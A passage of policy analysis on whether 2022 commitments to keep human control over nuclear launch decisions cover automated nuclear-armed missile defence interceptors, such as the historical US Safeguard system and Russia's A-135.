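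The 2022 wording is stricter because it covers both the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out. On a strict reading, people would have to be involved in identifying the warheads and in launching each interceptor, and even Safeguard would probably have failed that test. On a more lenient reading, "control" could include supervising the machine and being able to stop it. Safeguard's hold-fire controls would then have counted in its favour, at least for the longer-range Spartan, and it would matter a great deal whether the A-135 has anything similar.

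None of the four countries is known to deploy nuclear-armed interceptors, so their promises require no changes to their interceptors, and the drafters may never have considered such weapons. Russia, which does have such interceptors, joined neither statement. It did sign a joint declaration by the five recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, which said that each intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. An A-135 that fired at falling debris would be a clear example of unintended use. But the declaration does not require a person to approve a launch, and a Russian official could argue that well-tested automatic rules are a measure against unintended use.
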